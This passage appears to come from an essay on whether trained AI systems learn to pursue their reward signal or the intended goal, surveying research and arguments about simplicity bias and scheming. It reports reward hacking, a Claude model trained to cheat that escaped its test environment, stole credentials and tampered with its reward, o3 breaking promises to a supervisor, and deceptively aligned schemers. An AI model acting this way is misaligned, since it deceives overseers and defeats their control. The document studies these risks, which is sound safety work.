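A rule can also be long to describe but easy to learn. Suppose a rule adds or subtracts each of 1,000 inputs, with the signs chosen at random, and outputs whether the total is positive. Writing down the signs takes about 1,000 bits. But each input on its own is weakly correlated with the output, so a linear model can learn all the signs at once. Gradient descent would therefore learn this rule much sooner than parity, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is much higher.

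Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to compute the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. With 10 input bits there are 252 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes about 8 bits of program. With 12 there are 924, which takes about 10. After 10,000 training steps on freshly generated examples, a transformer had learned the task with 10 input bits but failed with 12 or more, even though the 12-bit version takes only about two more bits of program.

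Transformers performed better than MLPs when some labels were wrong, but worse when the parity involved more bits. The comparison is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings. Architectures also differ in how likely they are to compute parity with random weights. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that random LSTMs computed the parity of five bits over 60,000 times more often than a random choice among all functions would.

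Networks do sometimes learn shorter programs first. Both of Paren's networks found the correct rule from 8,000 examples, out of 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, when they could have memorised the answers. A network can therefore favour a short rule over memorising and still take very long to learn a short rule if partial progress towards it does not lower the loss.

### Whether the network can see its reward

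A feature can be available only if it is in the network's input, so the comparison between the reward hypotheses depends on what the designers feed in. In the box example, the agent receives the camera's image, where the digits are large and clear and predict the reward perfectly. A network that learns to read them has no error left. The check for a card is much less available, and when the view is clear, learning it would not reduce the error further. The order of learning therefore favours the signal hypothesis.

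In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy network receives an observation but not the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to update the weights, making an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected. The policy can therefore learn only from features of its observations that correlate with reward, such as the coin or the direction of travel in the video game.

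| What the network receives | Most available predictor of reward | Rule it would probably learn first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself, as an extra input | That number | The signal hypothesis |
| The camera's image of the display | The digits in the image | The signal hypothesis, because nothing trains a check for cards |
| A view of the world without the display or the reward | Visible things that raise the number on the box | A rule about the world, though perhaps not about the box |

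The third design doesn't guarantee the world-state hypothesis. If watering crops is the usual way to raise the number on the box, the policy may learn to water crops and keep watering them in a flood. The design doesn't rule out tampering either. A policy that happened to hold a card up to the camera during training would get a high reward, and the algorithm would make that action more likely, whether or not the policy could see the number.

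A language model trained on programming tasks can fall anywhere in the table. The final score usually arrives after the model has finished writing, so it isn't part of the text the model reads. But if the model can run the tests while it works, a line such as "12 of 12 tests passed" appears in its input. That line is short and looks the same in every task, whereas judging whether a program is correct means combining many details. The line would therefore be far more available than the program's correctness. This is an inference from the experiments on images and bits, which did not measure the availability of a reward signal.

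### Whether longer training changes an early preference

When two features agree on every training example, further training provides little signal for changing how much the network relies on each. Gradient starvation persisted however long the network trained. But the networks that Dragutinović and colleagues trained by gradient descent relied almost entirely on the digit at first, then slowly began to use the pixel too, although the two had never disagreed in training. The digit remained the stronger influence.

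When two features sometimes disagree, the errors that remain after a network learns the faster one can train it to use the slower one. In Paren's experiments, a transformer learning an 18-bit parity from 80,000 examples did no better than chance after 10,000 steps, even on its training data. After 100,000 steps it was right on every example, including those it hadn't trained on. He also trained networks on data with two usable features, one of which was right 85% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every version he tried. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' finding that networks switched features as the amount of data grew.

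More training steps don't help a network learn a hard feature if it can remove its errors in another way, such as by memorising the examples. Paren also combined five easy features, each of which predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, with a harder one that was always correct. After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, the networks had about 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but in most versions they had not learned to use the hard feature when it involved ten or more bits. When training used freshly generated examples, which prevent memorising, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse.

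An early preference can also be part of the best available fit, and then more training does not remove it. Lim and colleagues calculate how much a linear network relies, after training, on features that belong to different groups of examples. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and the other 5%, and each has its own feature of equal size. If the examples within each group have a variance of 0.1, the best fit gives the common group's feature a weight of 0.90 and the rare group's a weight of 0.33. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can remain even with the penalty on large outputs that corrected gradient starvation.

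What the agent watching the box learns depends on whether the reward matches the box or the card when a card is present. Suppose the designers put a card in one training example in 1,000 and kept the reward matched to the box. Only those examples would train the check for cards, so if it were otherwise as easy to learn as the digits, it would take about 1,000 times as many steps. If the digits took 500 steps, the check would take about 500,000, and a shorter training run would leave the signal hypothesis in place. If the reward matched the card instead, as it does in the original thought experiment, every example with a card would confirm the rule the network had learned first.

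## Simplicity relative to what a pretrained network already knows

A network that starts from random weights has to learn to read digits before it can use them. Developers instead build large agents by first training a network to predict a huge body of text or images (*pretraining*), then training it further on particular tasks (*fine-tuning*). A pretrained language model can often read a display already, and its training text describes cameras, examiners and people who cheat. Learning a reward hypothesis might then take only a small adjustment, so the relevant complexity of the hypothesis is the size of that adjustment. Two ways to measure it are to count the bits needed to describe the adjustment and to measure how much the network's behaviour changes.

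### Bits needed to describe the change

The first measure is K(h | q), the conditional complexity of a hypothesis h given q, which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland allow to contain the pretrained network's weights. If those weights already encode a concept of "the number on the box", a description of h only has to point to it.

No algorithm can calculate K(h | q), but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a related quantity that can be computed from training records. This *excess description length* adds up how far the loss on each new example is above its final level. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a feature in much the same way, but excess description length can start from a pretrained network instead of an untrained one. The losses amount to a description because someone with a copy of the starting network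 could rebuild the trained one from the encoded labels alone, by repeating the training.

Suppose two networks are fine-tuned on a task with two possible answers. Both start by guessing, with an excess loss of 1 bit per example, and end up right every time. The first network's excess loss halves after every example, so its total is 2 bits. The second keeps guessing for 500 examples before it improves, so its total is at least 500 bits. Fine-tuning probably brought out an ability that the first network already had and taught the second a new one. A test before fine-tuning would not have shown this difference, because both networks were still guessing.

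The comparison suggested earlier, between an agent trained on the box and one trained on the camera's reading, would therefore also work for pretrained networks if both agents start as copies of the same network. Donoway and colleagues show that what a network learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to its average performance, so we could learn little from the totals about how either agent handles a rare card.

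### Divergence from the starting policy

The usual measure of how far behaviour has moved is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over the answers π gives, of log2(π's probability for the answer / π₀'s probability for it)

If π always gives an answer that π₀ gives one time in eight, the divergence is 3 bits.

A change can be large by one measure and small by the other. Take a network that answers a million equally common yes-or-no questions and is 99.9% sure of each answer:

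| Change to the network | Bits to describe the change | Average divergence per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every answer | A few | About 10 bits |
| Reverse the answers to 100 questions picked at random | About 1,470 | About 0.001 bits |

The first change is simple but drastic, while the second is complicated but barely affects the average. The measures also differ in the example of the box and the camera. While the view is clear, agents acting on the two hypotheses may choose the same actions, so their policies are equally far from the starting policy on those inputs, even though the descriptions of the hypotheses can differ in length.

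### Reinforcement learning that stays close to its start

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a network learns to copy answers it is given. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers taught a language model with 3 billion weights to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

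The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels only by losing old skills.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to completion. They trained it to respond to an even digit with any even digit, and to an odd digit with any odd digit. Its divergence from the starting network on this new task predicted how much it forgot about an older task, with an R² of 0.96, and the same curve fitted both training methods. In the language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

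Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence from the starting network low. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer when the network sees a 4, and the starting network answers "4" with probability 50%, "8" with 20%, "0" with 5%, and an odd digit with 25%. The closest policy that is always right drops the odd digits and rescales the rest to 67%, 27% and 7%, which gives a divergence of 0.4 bits. Supervised training with "0" as the only label would produce a policy that is equally correct, but its divergence would be 4.3 bits.

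Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when reward is either 0 or 1, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex family, which may not be true of a real network. Their experiments still support the explanation, because supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues varied the use of negative examples separately from whether the network trained on its own answers, they found that the latter explained the reduced forgetting.

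The same rescaling applies to an agent's choice between improving the world and holding up a card. Suppose its starting policy improves the world 6% of the time, holds up a card 0.1% of the time, and otherwise does nothing useful. If the first two actions earn equal reward, the closest successful policy improves the world about 98% of the time and holds up the card about 2% of the time. The starting policy acts as a prior, and equal rewards keep the odds between them at 60 to 1. If only holding up the card earns the reward, the closest successful policy does so every time, and its divergence from the starting policy is about 10 bits.

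Change in behaviour and change in the weights are different measures. In the digit experiment, the summed size of the weight changes predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.34, and two more refined measures of weight change reached 0.58. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. A weight norm measured from the pretrained network would therefore be a third notion of closeness, with its own ranking of solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they measured forgetting, which is only indirect evidence about how an agent models its reward.

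### How a small divergence can permit a large change

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for diverging from the original model, partly to stop the fine-tuned model from exploiting errors in the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty would restrain an advanced agent much less than one might hope.

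Their starting policy is an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction to predict what trusted humans would do next. Its predictions are a weighted mixture of programs. For any program that predicts the humans well, there is a second one that behaves identically until some event E that has never happened, then picks actions that bring nearly the highest possible reward. Suppose this addition makes the program 30 bits longer. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions, so the humans' behaviour can't change the odds between them. Likewise, the box and the camera leave the odds between S and W unchanged.

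The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least 2^(−30) after E, so an agent can adopt it at a divergence of at most 30 bits. In general, and in bits,

divergence ≤ K(reward function) + K(E) + K(target) + a small constant

Here K(target) is the complexity of a number that combines the reward the new policy must reach with the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. "Add up all rewards" is a very short reward function, and many unprecedented events have short descriptions.

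The 30 bits count only once, and averaged over a million later actions they come to 0.00003 bits per action, so a limit has to apply to the agent's whole lifetime and be fairly tight. More data from the humans helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If nobody in the demonstrations put a card in front of the camera, the first time someone does would be such an event.

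The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the rating was the teacher's reward. The researchers fixed the total divergence the agent could use in one conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the allowance, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

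Adopting a behaviour that the starting model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations takes a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the starting model of them.

The experiment shows that a simple behaviour can be close to a pretrained model even when the people the model imitates would hardly ever behave that way. It doesn't confirm every step of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward generally have short descriptions. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator.

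This is compatible with the results on forgetting. In those tasks, ordinary good answers could earn the full reward, so the successful policy nearest to the starting policy was a good one. In the teaching experiment, a bad policy earned a high reward while diverging only slightly from the starting policy. Staying close to the starting policy favours the world-state hypothesis only if acting on that hypothesis earns about as much as tampering, or if the limit on divergence is too tight for the agent to reach the tampering policy.

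Cohen and colleagues propose a different starting policy for this reason. Their cautious imitator considers every sufficiently plausible model of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones and the human would never hold up a card, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and so does any policy with finite divergence from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently enough to be practical.

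### Documents that change which explanation is cheap

If pretraining determines how simple a hypothesis is for a network, changing the pretraining text should change what the network learns later. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this prediction with models from the AI company Anthropic. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

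Researchers wrote two large sets of artificial documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one set, Claude aims to maximise reward and hacks whenever it can. In the other, it follows the user's intent and never hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking without giving examples. The researchers trained each pretrained model on one of the sets, then gave it tasks with an incentive to cut corners.

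| | Before the documents | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest research model: responses that hack | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest research model: reasoning about maximising reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, a separate model: responses that hack | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about maximising reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

However, the pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in one of the other research models, and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in the smallest model.

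The anti-hacking documents made the models hack less but reason about reward more. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning about reward to the documents' claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Training on documents that discourage cheating can apparently still make reward a more prominent consideration for a model.

The experiment most relevant to inductive bias started with models that had read different documents. The researchers first trained them all to be helpful, after which they rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Hacking increased in all the models, but those that had read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often. The same rewards seem to have led the models to different accounts of the task, depending on what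 they had read earlier.

Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The documents totalled roughly 90 to 150 million tokens, all at the end of pretraining, so their claims were far more prominent than scattered mentions on the web would be. More realistic training afterwards removed the worst behaviour and weakened most of the other effects. A model's written reasoning also might not reveal why it acted as it did.

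Pretraining can also link hacking to other kinds of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic researchers whose models became more broadly misaligned after learning to hack. The researchers suggest that the models had learned in pretraining to associate hacking with misalignment. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment, which the researchers attribute to breaking that association. The post objects that a solution that depends on the wording of a prompt isn't a real solution. Even so, the result suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns from being rewarded for a hack.

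### When the network already has both concepts

"What the grader checks" and "what the user wanted" are both complicated to write out as programs, but a large language model probably has both concepts already. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper behind the experiments on o3, that any capable model has strong reason to represent the user it talks to, the developer who shapes it and the grader that scores it. If so, the difficulty of building either concept matters little to the comparison, and whatever makes the model use one of them during a task matters more.

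In their early experiments, models trained on invented documents could answer direct questions about what an authority preferred, but often did not use that information when they wrote code. To make the models more likely to recall it, the researchers removed a tag that had marked the invented documents and stopped mixing in ordinary text. Even then, the models seldom recalled it in some coding environments.

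An example with invented figures shows how much this kind of prominence, or *salience*, could matter. Suppose a model treats a programming task as "do what the grader checks" 2% of the time when the prompt leaves out the tests, and 20% of the time when it includes them. Otherwise it does what the user wanted. Shifting the model to always do what the grader checks would take a divergence of 5.6 bits without the tests and 2.3 bits with them.

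Now suppose that flawed tests accept 75% of the answers aimed at the grader and 50% of those aimed at the user. If each round of training reweights the two approaches by their success rates, the odds in favour of aiming at the grader are multiplied by 1.5 each round. Aiming at the grader becomes the more common approach after ten rounds if the tests are hidden, and after four if they are visible. If both approaches succeeded equally often, the odds would not change.

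Højmark and colleagues found a change of this general kind when they tested honesty in two o3 checkpoints. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a task it could finish only by using that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set claimed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

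| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader influenced the later checkpoint much more than the early one. The model might have formed a better concept of the grader during training, or become more inclined to use one it already had, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than it had before reading either. The researchers suspect that so much discussion of honesty made promises more salient.

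### Exploiting a grader without modelling it

A network can exploit a grader without representing what its reward depends on. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". Training may have reinforced this habit because it earned reward, but the model can do it without representing a grader at all. Conversely, a model that aims to please its grader may behave well when the grader rewards good work.

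A change in behaviour is better evidence of a reward hypothesis when only the model's beliefs about the grader have changed. A model that skips tests out of fixed habit should keep skipping them after learning that tests no longer count, whereas a model that relies on a belief about the grader should change what it does. The belief has to be about the grader in particular. In preliminary experiments, documents about a single authority shifted behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority they described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law preferred a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The later experiments therefore set two authorities against each other.

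By this measure, training a model to hack rewards teaches it more than isolated tricks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack. When Højmark and colleagues reversed what the grader and a rival authority preferred, this version shifted towards the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

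In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials to reach an answer key, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When no clear grader was present and misbehaviour would not earn a high score, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

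The signal hypothesis would predict tampering with a reward function, which is hard to explain as a habit like skipping tests. But the model's good behaviour elsewhere has more than one possible explanation. The model might hold a signal hypothesis that affects its actions only when a grader is visible, or it might have learned a broad set of cheating strategies that a visible grader triggers. Giving it contrasting documents about what the grader rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

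Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. When the testers altered the activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This links an internal representation of the grader to the model's behaviour, which observing behaviour alone cannot do. The tests do not show whether the model treats the grader's verdict as what its reward depends on or as evidence of whether it has done the task properly.

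## Arguments from simplicity to what a trained system wants

A preference for simple solutions might also help to predict what a trained system will want. Most writing on this question is about *schemers*, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines as AI systems that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. Arguments for expecting schemers have the same form as an argument for expecting the signal hypothesis:

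1. The trained network contains something that works as a goal or as a reward hypothesis.
2. Training prefers simple solutions.
3. A network with a simpler goal is a simpler solution overall.
4. The goal in question is simpler than its rivals.
5. The difference is large enough to outweigh other pressures and the accidents of training.

The conclusion needs all five, so someone can accept that training prefers simple solutions and still doubt that it tells us much about goals.

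### Goals that training does not have to specify

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) covers most of these steps. Hubinger imagines training so varied that a system can succeed only by understanding exactly what its designers want. He compares three kinds of system that would then do equally well:

- An *internally aligned* system has the designers' goal written into it.
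- A *corrigibly aligned* system has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the designers want.
- A *deceptively aligned* system, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and does what the designers want so that training will leave that goal alone.

Hubinger compares three kinds of system by adding up the complexity of each one's world model, planning procedure and objective. All three need much the same world model and planning procedure, so only the objective makes a difference. The internally aligned system has to store the designers' whole goal. The corrigibly aligned one stores directions for finding that goal, which are shorter but easy to get wrong, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person. The schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal available, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out the rest by reasoning.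 Its advantage grows as the designers' goal becomes more complicated.

A commenter on the talk objects that the schemer also has to represent the designers' goal, because it aims at that goal throughout training. If the schemer's world model already contains a convenient pointer to the goal, an honest system can use the same pointer, and most of the schemer's advantage disappears.

The argument also depends on how many goals could give a system a reason to perform well in training. Almost any long-term goal could, so training can settle on a very simple one. The signal hypothesis doesn't allow this choice, because it ties reward to one particular thing. Carlsmith's closest category to that hypothesis is a system that wants reward within the current *episode*, roughly the period over which training scores it. He lists such systems among the alternatives to schemers, so if simplicity favours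 schemers, it counts against these systems.

An audience member asked Hubinger whether a system could simply point to its reward signal, and he thought this unlikely. The signal could mean the output of a formula or the state of some transistors, and he considers both complicated to describe in terms of the system's surroundings. He expects a simpler pointer to refer to something like people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes nearly the opposite view, that seeking reward is a simple goal and requires no extra reasoning about means.

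People may disagree because they are imagining different agents. An agent that has learned only about farms and power lines has no ready description of a transistor in its training computer, whereas a language model that has read about graders already has the concept of a grader.

Hubinger also expects training to include cases that separate the two, in which the designers change the stored number but not their instructions, and reward the system for following the instructions. This would penalise a system that cared about the stored number. But a signal hypothesis about whichever number the training algorithm actually uses would still fit every case, as with Cohen's button for cancelling rewards.

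### What to count

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes arguments that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless something strongly favours the Ys. Hubinger begins with such a count, arguing that there is essentially one way to have exactly the designers' goal but a huge number of ways to have some other long-term goal.

Carlsmith separates two versions of this argument. In the strict version, every system that scores well is equally likely, so schemers get most of the probability. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. Knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little if Bob might prefer Mexican food. The weaker "hazy" version is that many goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He finds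 the hazy version more persuasive, though he admits it is informal and unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples perfectly. Almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. By the same counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but in practice such networks generalise.

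Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data but do no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give each possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In the example of the box and the camera, if the only options are the world-state hypothesis and the signal hypothesis, each gets a probability of 1/2. If we divide the signal hypothesis into the number the camera reads, the number in the wire and the number in the computer's memory, those three together get 3/4. Dividing up the world-state hypothesis instead would make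 that hypothesis more probable.

The parody has limits too. Researchers spent decades developing methods that generalise, so the success of today's networks doesn't show that it was always unreasonable to expect overfitting. The new sums also come from the same source as the training sums. Similarly, the agent that learned to run right would have succeeded on any number of new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. That success would not be evidence about which goal the agent learned, because an agent with either goal would succeed on those levels.

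Counting weight settings would be better than counting functions or goals. Peleg and Hein's randomly drawn networks classified most new images correctly, so counting weight settings doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion about overfitting. But nobody in this debate has counted the weight settings that produce schemers, or those that produce either reward hypothesis.

One could also give longer goals less weight, which is close to what Hubinger does when he compares only the simplest goal of each kind. The number of goals then matters much less. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, a thousand goals that are each 20 bits longer than the simplest one together weigh only about 0.1% as much.

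Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens these arguments to creationists' calculations that a working protein is very unlikely to arise at random. Those calculations leave out selection, and Carlsmith raises a similar worry about the strict counting argument. If schemers' goals outnumbered other goals by 2^100 to 1, and each training step could rule out half the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to remove that advantage. He understands that a large training run may take more than a million steps.

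This reply works only if something in training favours the rarer goal. He thinks the extra reasoning that schemers have to do might make training favour the rarer goal in their case. But the rewards can't favour one of the two reward hypotheses over the other while the view of the box is clear.

### Whether there is a goal to be simple

Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network contains a separate goal. They call the view that goals are real and explain behaviour *goal realism*. On their view, *goal reductionism*, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is only a label for some of the resulting patterns. They argue that general machinery able to pursue any goal is less efficient than machinery specialised for the task at hand, so training is unlikely to produce a slot that could hold any goal.

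Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In one of their examples, a hospital's software asks a language model for many plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the software generated vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't scheme to prevent lawsuits.

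Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. The puzzle closely resembles the choice between the box and the camera. Where most black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that the frog has no precise inner goal to discover. Evolution and training only have to produce behaviour that works in the situations an animal or a network is likely to meet.

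The reductionist view undermines arguments based on counting goals or measuring their length, but it still allows questions about behaviour. We can test whether the frog snaps at a dangled black bead, or whether an agent holds a card up to the camera. A goal reductionist can therefore drop the term "reward hypothesis" and still ask whether the box or the camera's reading controls the agent's choices.

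Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. For example, a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed subtle signs that it could misbehave undetected, and networks prefer functions that change slowly with their input. For the box and the camera, this bias could favour either hypothesis. An agent that seizes a rare chance to tamper changes its behaviour abruptly, but an agent that distinguishes a card from a similar-looking display also has to respond very differently to two similar images.

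### Short goals that need long machinery

Hubinger's calculation assumes that a simpler goal makes the whole network simpler. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer has to work out why doing well in training serves its goal and watch for a chance to act, which might take extra weights. Hubinger answers that this reasoning happens while the network runs, so it takes more computation but no extra weights. This answer holds if the network's planning machinery is already general enough to do the reasoning.

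The same problem affects the two reward hypotheses. Suppose that an agent's planner can forecast the number on the box but not what the camera will read. The signal hypothesis takes 5 bits to state and the world-state hypothesis takes 25, but the agent can't act on the signal hypothesis until something connects the planner's forecasts to the camera's reading. Suppose that this connection takes 30 bits. If training had also required the agent to predict the camera's images, the connection would already exist. With these invented figures:

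| What the planner can already forecast | Reward hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits to connect it to the planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the box's number | Signal | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Only the box's number | World-state | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| The box's number and the camera's images | Signal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The box's number and the camera's images | World-state | 25 | 0 | 25 |

For the first planner, the hypothesis that is shorter to state produces the more complex network. So we can predict little from the length of a reward hypothesis unless we also know what the rest of the network can do.

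A complicated goal can likewise require few extra weights if the network already has the concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but a network that has learned both concepts may need hardly any more weights to aim at wabi-sabi than at pleasure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* applies similar reasoning to honesty and helpfulness. Language models learn these concepts early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape the models' motives, although a model can learn a concept without being motivated by it.

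If training searched hard for the simplest goal, it might produce very odd ones. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal in some network's world model. He finds it hard to believe that a strong simplicity bias would then favour hydrogen even if the system had spent all its training collecting gold coins. Goals may be easier to adopt when they concern things that matter in training, but that would also make the designers' goal and reward itself easier to adopt. By the same reasoning, it would favour both numbers in the box example.

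He also questions whether the usual justification for a simplicity bias applies to goals. Simple theories often predict well because many patterns in the world are simple, but there may be no true goal for a simple guess to match. A hypothesis about reward differs because a card placed in front of the camera can prove it wrong.

### What a few bits are worth

To estimate how many fewer weights a simpler goal could need, Carlsmith supposes that a network has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. A 50-bit label is enough to tell them all apart. If each bit takes one weight, pointing to a concept of average complexity uses at most 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest one. In a network with a trillion weights, that is one part in 20 billion.

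He compares savings of this kind with the extra computation a schemer needs for its reasoning. If a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to work out that it should do well in training, that reasoning takes up 0.1% of its steps. Even if a schemer saved all the weights needed to store a concept like honesty, which he puts at no more than a million, it would save only 0.0001% of the network's weights. He therefore thinks that schemers' disadvantage in speed outweighs their advantage in simplicity. But he calls the calculation hazy, and both effects could be too small to matter if training leaves much *slack*, meaning that it doesn't push a system to its best possible score.

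Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simple goal helps only by freeing weights for other work, saving 50 weights in a trillion changes almost nothing. If training instead halves a solution's probability for every extra bit, as the universal prior does, a solution that is 50 bits simpler is about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith draws this distinction and finds the argument about freeing weights more convincing.

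Hubinger asks how many bits of selection "underwater" we are, meaning how strongly training favours schemers by default. He thinks fairly simple measures might overcome a 10-bit deficit, but a 10,000-bit deficit might require a fundamental change in how people train AI systems. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

The same ambiguity affects the reward hypotheses. A difference of 20 weights would be negligible in a large network, but 20 bits in the prior would mean odds of about a million to one. The extra reasoning that slows a schemer has no close counterpart here, because an agent trying to raise the camera's number can behave straightforwardly while the camera's view is clear.

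Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but he thinks developers won't favour speed, because doing so makes networks generalise badly. He cites an experiment on translation networks of different sizes, in which those just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new text. He treats the smallest network that fits as the fastest solution. But by the measure Carlsmith often uses, the simplest solution is the one that needs the fewest weights. The smallest network could therefore also count as the simplest, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that speed is the problem.

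### Whether the path of training matters

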